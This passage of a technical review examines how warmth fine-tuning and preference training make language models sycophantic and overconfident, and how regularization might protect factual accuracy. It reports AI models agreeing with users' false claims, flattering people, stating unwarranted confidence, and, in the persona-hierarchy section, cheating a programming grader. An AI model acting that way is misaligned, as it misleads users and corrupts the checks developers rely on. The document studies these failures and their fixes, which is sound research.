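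*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found a cleaner separation, with one direction in a model's activations for agreeing with users' false claims and another for agreeing with their true ones. Steering along the first direction changed sycophancy moderately but barely affected agreement with true claims. The two findings are compatible, since agreeing with a user who is right is different from accepting a correction from a textbook. A model could have separate directions for agreeing with true and false claims while using shared weights to learn new information.

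Shapira and colleagues did not test warm models, but their account suggests how warmth fine-tuning might work. It could make a model give more weight to every claim in a conversation, in which case a warm model would also become more likely to accept a false claim from a textbook. Or it could add weight only to the user's claims and leave the textbook's influence unchanged, which would fit an accommodating character better.

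The researchers also found no consistent overlap between the tendency to agree with false beliefs and the tendency to praise poor work or endorse a user's moral views. A warm model may flatter people and accept their factual claims for different reasons.

### Errors with no belief to agree with

Both explanations are about agreement, but warm models also make more errors when there is no false belief to agree with. On plain questions, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', about two-thirds of the 11-point gap on questions with a false belief. The increase on plain questions was largest on MedQA, where the user gives symptoms and asks for an answer.

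Some plain questions indirectly invite agreement. A user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack may hope that it can, and a request for an article promoting a conspiracy theory gives the model a claim to agree with. A trivia question about a politician's resignation doesn't invite agreement in either way, yet warm models also made more errors on TriviaQA.

A shift in character might also explain these errors, though researchers have not tested this. Most people's closest friends know less medicine than a doctor. A model that learns to write more like a friend might also give answers more like a friend's. If so, training a model to sound like a kind physician should cause fewer medical errors than training it to sound like a kind friend, even if people find both equally warm.

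## What do rated responses teach about confidence?

Preference training can make a model overconfident without reducing what it knows. If raters slightly favour answers that sound sure or agree with the user, the model learns to give such answers. Reward models are biased toward stated confidence, though developers can partly correct this. It is less clear how strongly human raters prefer agreement, or how much harm comes from rewarding warmth itself.

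### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF scores each response as a whole, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, so one number covers both what the response says and how it says it. That number is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can over-optimize it. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

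$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the copy it started from, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the price of departing from the original. The model that does best under this objective gives each response the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

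If raters choose one response over another with probability *p*, the reward model's standard loss is lowest when their rewards differ by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a model can give the same answer with either 90% or 60% stated confidence, and the answer is right 60% of the time. The rater can't check it and picks the more confident version 56 times in 100, which gives a reward gap of 0.24. Before training, the model uses the more confident version 20% of the time.

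| | Surer replies | Average stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 66% | 60% |
| After training, β = 1 | 24% | 67% | 60% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| After training, β = 0.05 | 97% | 89% | 60% |

With a weak penalty, a preference the rater would hardly notice becomes the model's normal way of speaking. Accuracy stays at 60% because the training taught the model nothing about the answer. A rater who could check the answer would presumably mark down the more confident version when it was wrong, so training would favor confidence only when the answer was right.

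The same arithmetic applies if the two versions differ in whether they agree with the user. Real training does not reach this optimum, and real rewards reflect many qualities, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human ratings for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression then used those features to predict which response the rater chose, and it was right 71.3% of the time.

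Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters chose. A single feature changed the probability of a choice by at most about six percentage points, the same size as the preference in the example above. Raters also favoured truthful responses, which worked against agreeing with users who were wrong.

When Sharma and colleagues then optimized responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the model by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to its prompt. This version picked more truthful responses from the same candidates, so the ordinary version must sometimes have ranked less truthful responses above more truthful ones.

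However, agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it may be harmless. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a grader that also judged whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to ratings from Anthropic's crowdworkers, from members of the public who vote between rival models on Chatbot Arena, and from Community Alignment's annotators in five countries. The table shows how many percentage points more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

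| Claims | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The differences between datasets support this conclusion, since people who vote for a favourite chatbot apparently reward unwarranted agreement much more than annotators recruited to represent diverse values do.

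But modest preferences can have large effects after optimization. When two responses in Anthropic's data differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time, slightly above the 56% in the example. Some of that preference must come from cases where the agreeable response was simply better. Even then, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement with valid claims may teach a model to agree in general.

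### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favor responses that state high confidence, even though preference data rarely includes responses that end with a confidence score. They took pairs of good and bad responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score out of 10. When one copy of a response had a high score and another had a low score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

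Leng and colleagues devised two corrections for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm typically used in RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model, so that a high score earns more on good responses and a low score earns more on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

In this formula, *r̂* is the reward for the response without its confidence line, *r̄* is a running average of past rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a response with an *r̂* of 1.5 gets a final reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. For a response with an *r̂* of 0.5, the final rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average.

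These are the ECEs of stated confidence when the models answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Model | Test | SFT only | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Llama3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Llama3-8B | MMLU (professional subjects) | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 |
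| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU (professional subjects) | 0.413 | 0.430 | 0.372 | 0.369 |

Both corrections beat ordinary PPO in every row, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of ordinary PPO's. The models also scored about as well as before on conversation tests.

The table gives less support to the paper's claim that RLHF makes calibration worse. In Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered ECE in all three rows, partly because accuracy rose. In Mistral-7B, the increases in ECE were under two points. These results are closer to Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF added little miscalibration after instruction tuning, although they measured token confidence.

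PPO-C's 0.046 on CommonsenseQA also makes the method look better than it is. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the PPO-C model gave the right answer higher confidence about 58% of the time, compared with 59% for the SFT model and 50% by chance. PPO-C seems to have lowered confidence overall to match the model's accuracy, which doesn't help a user tell which answers to check.

Neither correction uses the true answers. A "good" response is one that the original raters or the reward model preferred, so if those preferences favored agreeable errors, both methods could teach the model to be confident in those errors.

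### Preference collapse

The two-response example also shows how a model can end up with stronger preferences than its raters. If the model starts with an even split and β is 0.1, raters who choose 56 to 44 produce a model that chooses 92 to 8. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. For a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*, it means that

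$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

where the right-hand side is the share of raters who prefer *y_w*. Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They did not test that step on its own. He and colleagues' experiment supports it, though, since the worst overconfidence they saw followed DPO on pairs that differed only in the choice of letter.

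The repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is a further round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, in which only the answer letter counts toward the loss. Xiao and colleagues applied it to four preference-trained models, then tested them on new questions from the same three benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. The table compares the ECE of token confidence with that of temperature scaling.

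| Model | Test questions | Before | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | Same benchmarks | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | Same benchmarks | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Same benchmarks | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
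| OLMo 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | Same benchmarks | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy rose by one to nine points in every row. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, did as well or better for two of the four models.

He and colleagues made Llama 7B overconfident by training it on answer letters, yet practice with answer letters helped Xiao and colleagues' models. The difficulty of the questions probably explains the difference. On an easy word-matching task, more certainty nearly always lowers the loss. Xiao and colleagues' models got only 43% to 63% of comparable questions right before the repair, so certainty often raised the loss. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the correct letter 1% probability, compared with 0.5 when it gives that letter 60%.

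The repair has a limit. When Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama on the text of the questions, its accuracy on the same benchmarks rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even though the training explicitly penalized miscalibration. A model trained on the penalty alone reached an ECE near zero by guessing at random.

GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the repaired models' conversational responses to the originals' in 46% to 62% of comparisons. The repair therefore seems to do little harm to conversational style, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep a friendly tone. But the study covers only answer letters, and none of its models had been fine-tuned for tone.

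### Credit for "I don't know"

Developers also judge models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

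OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of that research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. An answer is then worth

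$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and the models' answers in the table would earn −4 and −51 points per hundred questions. The comparison is rough, because nobody had told the models about the penalty.

The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from that incentive. It still means that a developer who checks a friendlier model only for accuracy might not notice that the model has stopped answering "I don't know".

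Training can also reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for being right:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\bigl(q-\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, and that maximum rises with *p*, so the model does not have to trade accuracy for honesty about its confidence.

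*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could teach a model to be wrong on purpose. An honest answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn zero.

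Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, while their reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. The method needs questions with known answers. A developer could mix such questions into training for tone, but the reward can't score a reply to someone who is grieving.

### Rewarding empathy

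Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment that rewarded warmth directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages, each with a description of the user and the situation. A second model scored each response for how well it showed an understanding of the user's feelings, how warm it was and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a penalty for length and a smaller term for general quality. The quality term included accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

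| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty on MASK | 26% | 20% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87% | 87% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between empathy and factual recall. The evidence is thin, since they trained one model once. The drop on MASK could easily be chance, and the drop on TriviaQA is about two standard errors. They also didn't run the control they asked of the warmth study, which would mean training on the same messages with a reward that leaves out empathy. Without it, training on emotional conversations could explain the loss just as well as the reward could.

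Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared grading rubrics for an automated judge that either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize these values showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than those trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked values likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. So rewarding kindness can increase inappropriate agreement, at least in one small model, but the effect was modest and depended on how the rubric described the value.

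### The GPT-4o reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The company had wanted to improve the model's default personality. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

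OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

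The update scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

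The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, it would have scored better on both the ratings and the reward.

The case doesn't show how much the thumbs-based reward contributed, because OpenAI published no results for versions of the model with one change removed. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI gave no figures for factual accuracy or calibration, so the case is evidence about flattery and approval, but provides little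 evidence about whether the friendlier GPT-4o was less accurate or more often confident in wrong answers.

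## Does limiting drift protect accuracy?

Limiting drift can protect a model's facts, depending on what the developer limits. Researchers who fine-tuned models on new facts preserved most of the old ones by keeping the models' outputs close to the originals, but far fewer by keeping the weights close. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for tone, where keeping the outputs close poses a problem because the developer wants to change them.

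Such restraints are called regularization. A developer can penalize changes to the weights or outputs, freeze some weights, or remove the harmful part of each update.

### Penalizing changes to the weights

The simplest penalty, known as L2, adds the squared distance from the original weights θ₀ to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

The number λ sets the price of moving. Every weight costs the same to move, although a given fact may depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, charges more for the weights that matter to the old task:

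$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

*F*ᵢ is the Fisher information of weight *i*. To estimate it, a developer runs the model on examples of the old task and averages the squared gradient of the log-probability the model assigns to its answers. If one weight has an *F* of 4 and another has an *F* of 0.01, moving each by 0.1 at λ = 1 adds 0.02 to the penalty for the first and 0.00005 for the second.

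For small changes, this weighted sum is roughly the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs on the old task, so EWC indirectly limits how much those outputs change. The method is crude because it ignores how changes to different weights combine. It also needs examples of the old task, and few people who fine-tune a model have its pretraining data.

### Penalizing changes to the outputs

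A developer can also measure the change in outputs directly. If the original model gives each possible next token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), and the tuned model gives it *q*(*v*), the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose both models are asked for the capital of Australia. The original model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.28, compared with zero if the probabilities had not changed, and the tuned model's top answer is now Sydney, which is wrong.

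Self-distillation adds this quantity to the ordinary loss. A frozen earlier copy of the model, called the teacher, supplies *p* at every token of the training data:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Kaplan and colleagues, whose experiments on invented places appeared earlier, also tested ways to prevent the forgetting they had found. They first trained their small Qwen model for one pass on facts it knew well, so that it learned the question-and-answer format. They then froze a copy as the teacher and continued training the model on the same mix of known and new facts. When they used the untouched original as the teacher instead, the model learned new facts much more slowly and did worst on the old ones, perhaps because the penalty for drifting from the teacher also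 made the new format harder to learn.

Self-distillation was compared with several methods that act on the weights, each at its best setting. One of these, weight decay, pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their original values.

| Method | Old facts still right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 toward an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
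| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93%, and it fell two points with self-distillation, compared with fifteen with ordinary SFT. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, self-distillation kept about 95% of the old facts, compared with 85% or 86% for ordinary SFT.

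### Why holding the outputs works better

The associative memory described earlier suggests a reason. A new fact about Bergadena changes the weights about as much as one about Loc_fcfb46ee, so a penalty on weight change is about the same for both, although only the Bergadena fact affects the answer about Milan. A KL penalty responds to shifts in the probabilities of the countries, where the damage appears.

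Kaplan and colleagues tested whether self-distillation works simply by making training gentler. They trained a model on 10,000 new places with realistic names, using an L2 penalty with the same average strength as self-distillation. The model lost about 10 points of accuracy on old facts, as it did with no penalty. Under self-distillation, the model's internal representations of old places moved by about 5%, no more than when the new places had random identifiers instead of names.

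They then applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. The loss fell to about 3 points when these were the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, but stayed at about 10 when they were picked at random. The penalty seems to work by preserving how the model ranks plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece.

But the training questions were not about Milan, so the protection had to extend to similar questions outside the data. Half of the training questions were about well-known facts of the same kinds as the test, which favours this. Ordinary instruction data is a harder case. In the Alpaca experiment described earlier, Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation and training only the attention layers. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge model picks a model's responses over reference ones. The untrained model scored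 38.8%.

| Training | Fall in factual accuracy from its peak | Change from before training | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

These results are encouraging, but at the end of training self-distillation answered only 13 more of the 229 factual questions correctly than ordinary SFT. AlpacaEval scores for the same untrained model varied by two points between runs, so the top two scores are effectively tied. Ordinary SFT also scored 86.9% on the factual questions after its third pass, higher than either restrained model's final score. A developer who stopped there would have protected accuracy without using either restraint, provided the responses were already good enough.

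### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of copies at different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The copies trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old ability, while SFT copies that did equally well on the new task lost much more of theirs.

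The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.71).

The fit was tighter, at 0.96, in a toy problem that the researchers could train to completion many times. A small network had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They retrained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, and measured how well it still recognized clothes. In this toy problem they also tried other predictors:

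| Predictor of forgetting | *R*² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

This agrees with the results for the penalties. The weights can move a long way without much forgetting, and sometimes a small movement does a lot of damage.

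Reinforcement learning probably drifts less than SFT because it is on-policy, which means the model trains on responses it has just written. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 50%. Training only on its correct attempts raises the two correct answers to 80% and 20%. If an SFT dataset happens to use only the rarer correct answer, training on it raises that answer to 100%. Both tuned models always answer correctly, but the divergence from the tuned model to the original is log 2 (0.69) with on-policy training and log 10 (2.3) with SFT.

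In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

Later tests gave weaker support to the rule that more divergence means more forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning drifts and forgets less than SFT, but across its models, methods and datasets the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught new knowledge to two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting. On a set of biomedical questions, it often went with less, though each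 correlation came from only six data points.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect such exceptions. Divergence measured on the new task is informative about the old task only if the two kinds of data are similar enough. A model could stay very close to its original outputs on cheerful chat and still change its answers about medicine.

The rule may not hold for tone. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the rule and shows that two models with the same success rate can differ in divergence, because one has moved more probability among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Tone training mostly moves probability among right answers, since a plain answer and a warm one can both be right. If the rule applies to tone, unusual phrasing should cause forgetting even when every fact in the training data is correct.

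The cold models in the warmth experiment fit this prediction. They lost little accuracy, and neutral responses are presumably closer to what an instruct model already writes. Shi and colleagues' no-tone models fit it less well. They were trained on ChatGPT's original responses, which were probably less unusual for the models than the warm rewrites, but they often lost just as much accuracy. Nobody has reported the divergence for either set of models, so both readings are guesses.

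### Restricting which weights can move

Freezing part of a model is a blunter restraint. Besides its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of what the model needs to recall facts. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their training on new facts while letting only some of the weights change:

| Weights that could change | Old facts still right | New facts learned |
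|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Output matrices of the feed-forward layers | 91.8% | 8.6% |
| Input matrices of the feed-forward layers | 88.3% | 24.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Everything | 78.0% | 94.6% |

The model forgot less when it learned less. Freezing the feed-forward layers preserved old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This makes the method useless for teaching medicine, but it would suit a developer who wants to change only the model's tone. The Alpaca results suggest that training only the attention layers can still improve how a model responds, with a small loss in quality.

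In the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, training all the attention weights no longer protected the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix to restore the protection.

Although LoRA trains few parameters, it limits only the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, not how far it can move. In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, the model forgot slightly more with a rank-16 update than with a rank-64 one. Yang and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from LoRA over full fine-tuning. When both methods taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about the same number of new answers, LoRA made it forget fewer MMLU questions than full fine-tuning did (176 against 188) but more MedQA questions (286 against 264).

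The warmth experiment also supports this, since Mistral-Small lost 15 points on plain questions after training with LoRA. Full fine-tuning might have done more harm, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not train matching models that way. LoRA may be more useful for protecting calibration, since Zhu and colleagues found that SFT damaged calibration much less with LoRA than with full training.

### Removing the conflict from the gradient

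A developer with examples of the facts to be protected can correct each update before applying it. Gradient projection subtracts the part of the tone gradient that points against the factual gradient:

$$g' = g_{\text{tone}}-\frac{g_{\text{tone}}\cdot g_{\text{fact}}}{\lVert g_{\text{fact}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{fact}}$$

In the earlier example with two weights, the factual gradient was (0.6, 0.8) and the tone gradient was (1, −1). Their dot product is −0.2 and the factual gradient has length 1, so the corrected gradient is (1, −1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84). Its dot product with the factual gradient is zero, so the step leaves the factual loss unchanged to first order. At a learning rate of 0.1, the tone loss falls by 0.196 instead of 0.2.

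The correction removes little progress here because the two gradients are nearly at right angles. The share of progress that remains is 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. If cos φ were −0.9, only 19% would remain.

Projection also doesn't account for the curvature of the loss. With the curvature of 10 used earlier, this corrected step would still raise the factual loss by about 0.098. At a learning rate of 0.01, the rise would be about 0.001, so the method needs small steps.

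Yang and colleagues use a simpler rule that updates a weight at each step only if its two gradients have the same sign. In the example, only the first weight would move. The factual loss would fall by 0.06, but the tone loss would fall by 0.1, about half of what projection achieves.

Their rule did better in real models than that example suggests. The table shows how many answers Qwen2.5 1.5B learned and forgot in their experiment on new knowledge. A-GEM is a projection method.

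| Method | MMLU learned | MMLU forgotten | MedQA learned | MedQA forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 168 | 188 | 191 | 264 |
| EWC | 164 | 178 | 165 | 209 |
| A-GEM | 129 | 4 | 155 | 1 |
| Sign rule | 168 | 0 | 193 | 0 |

EWC barely helped on MMLU. The two methods that used gradients almost eliminated forgetting, but they were given every question they were meant to protect, and nobody can list every fact a language model has learned. When Yang and colleagues gave the sign rule only some of the known questions and tested it on the rest, the model forgot 10.9% of the MMLU questions and 11.6% of the MedQA ones, compared with 26.0% and 50.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

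Rewording the questions also weakened the protection. The experiment used four formats for each question, two for training and two for testing. The sign rule lost 98 MMLU questions in the unfamiliar formats, compared with 263 for ordinary fine-tuning. All four formats were multiple choice, and a chat with a worried user differs from them more than they differ from each other. A model protected on exam questions might still lose accuracy on the same facts in conversation.

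### The cost to tone

KL penalties are standard in RLHF. Lambert explains that the usual intuition is to keep the model close to its original style. In tone training, however, the developer wants to move away from that style.

A small calculation shows how directly the two aims collide. Suppose the warm training responses always begin with "Oh", which the original model would write 1% of the time, and always give Canberra as the capital, which it would answer 70% of the time. If the original model is the teacher and training runs until the loss stops falling, a token that always appears in the training data ends up with the probability

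$$q=\frac{1+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

where *p* is its original probability.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | "Oh" (originally 1%) | "Canberra" (originally 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 97% |
| 1 | 51% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 73% |

A penalty strong enough to keep the model's confidence about Canberra near 70% also removes most of the friendliness. A weak penalty allows the friendliness but does little to keep the confidence near 70%. Real training stops well before this limit, but the trade-off remains whenever the penalty applies equally to every token.

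A model whose drift was limited during fine-tuning can look more accurate simply because it learned less of the warm tone. Any fair comparison of errors has to use models that are equally warm.

One option is to apply the penalty on tasks where the developer wants the model's behavior to stay the same. *RL Forgets!* argues for measuring divergence on the old task, and proves that keeping it small limits forgetting. For single answers, a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives a simple version of this limit. If the average divergence on a set of factual questions is *D*, the chance of a right answer can't fall by more than √(*D*/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002.

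The closest experiment on persona data is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies why a quirk learned under one system prompt appears under others. The work was partly inspired by an OpenAI chatbot that learned creature metaphors while playing a nerdy persona and then mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with and without a KL penalty that applied only when there was no system prompt.

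The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama. Under the training prompt, the models mentioned goblins slightly more often than they did without the penalty. So a penalty can preserve most of a model's behaviour without suppressing a trained speaking style, as long as the two occur in different contexts.

Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Ordinary training raised coding accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated on half the problems. A KL penalty under the training prompt stopped the cheating and left accuracy at 40.7%. A penalty under the default prompt stopped nearly all of the cheating and left accuracy at 44.2%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the difference in accuracy is only suggestive.

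They did not test factual accuracy, and their method would not help every user of a warm assistant. It could keep a plain mode reliable while a separate warm mode gave wrong answers. When someone is sad and has a medical question, the same reply has to provide both warmth and facts, and the warm models lost the most accuracy in this situation. The developer would then have to apply the penalty to the words that carry the answer but not to the sympathetic ones. This seems feasible for short factual answers but much harder for advice, where softening a correction may itself be the error.

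If warm models make mistakes because they have learned to act like an accommodating friend, protecting plain trivia questions would not address the problem either. The protected examples would need to include messages from users who are upset or who state a false belief.

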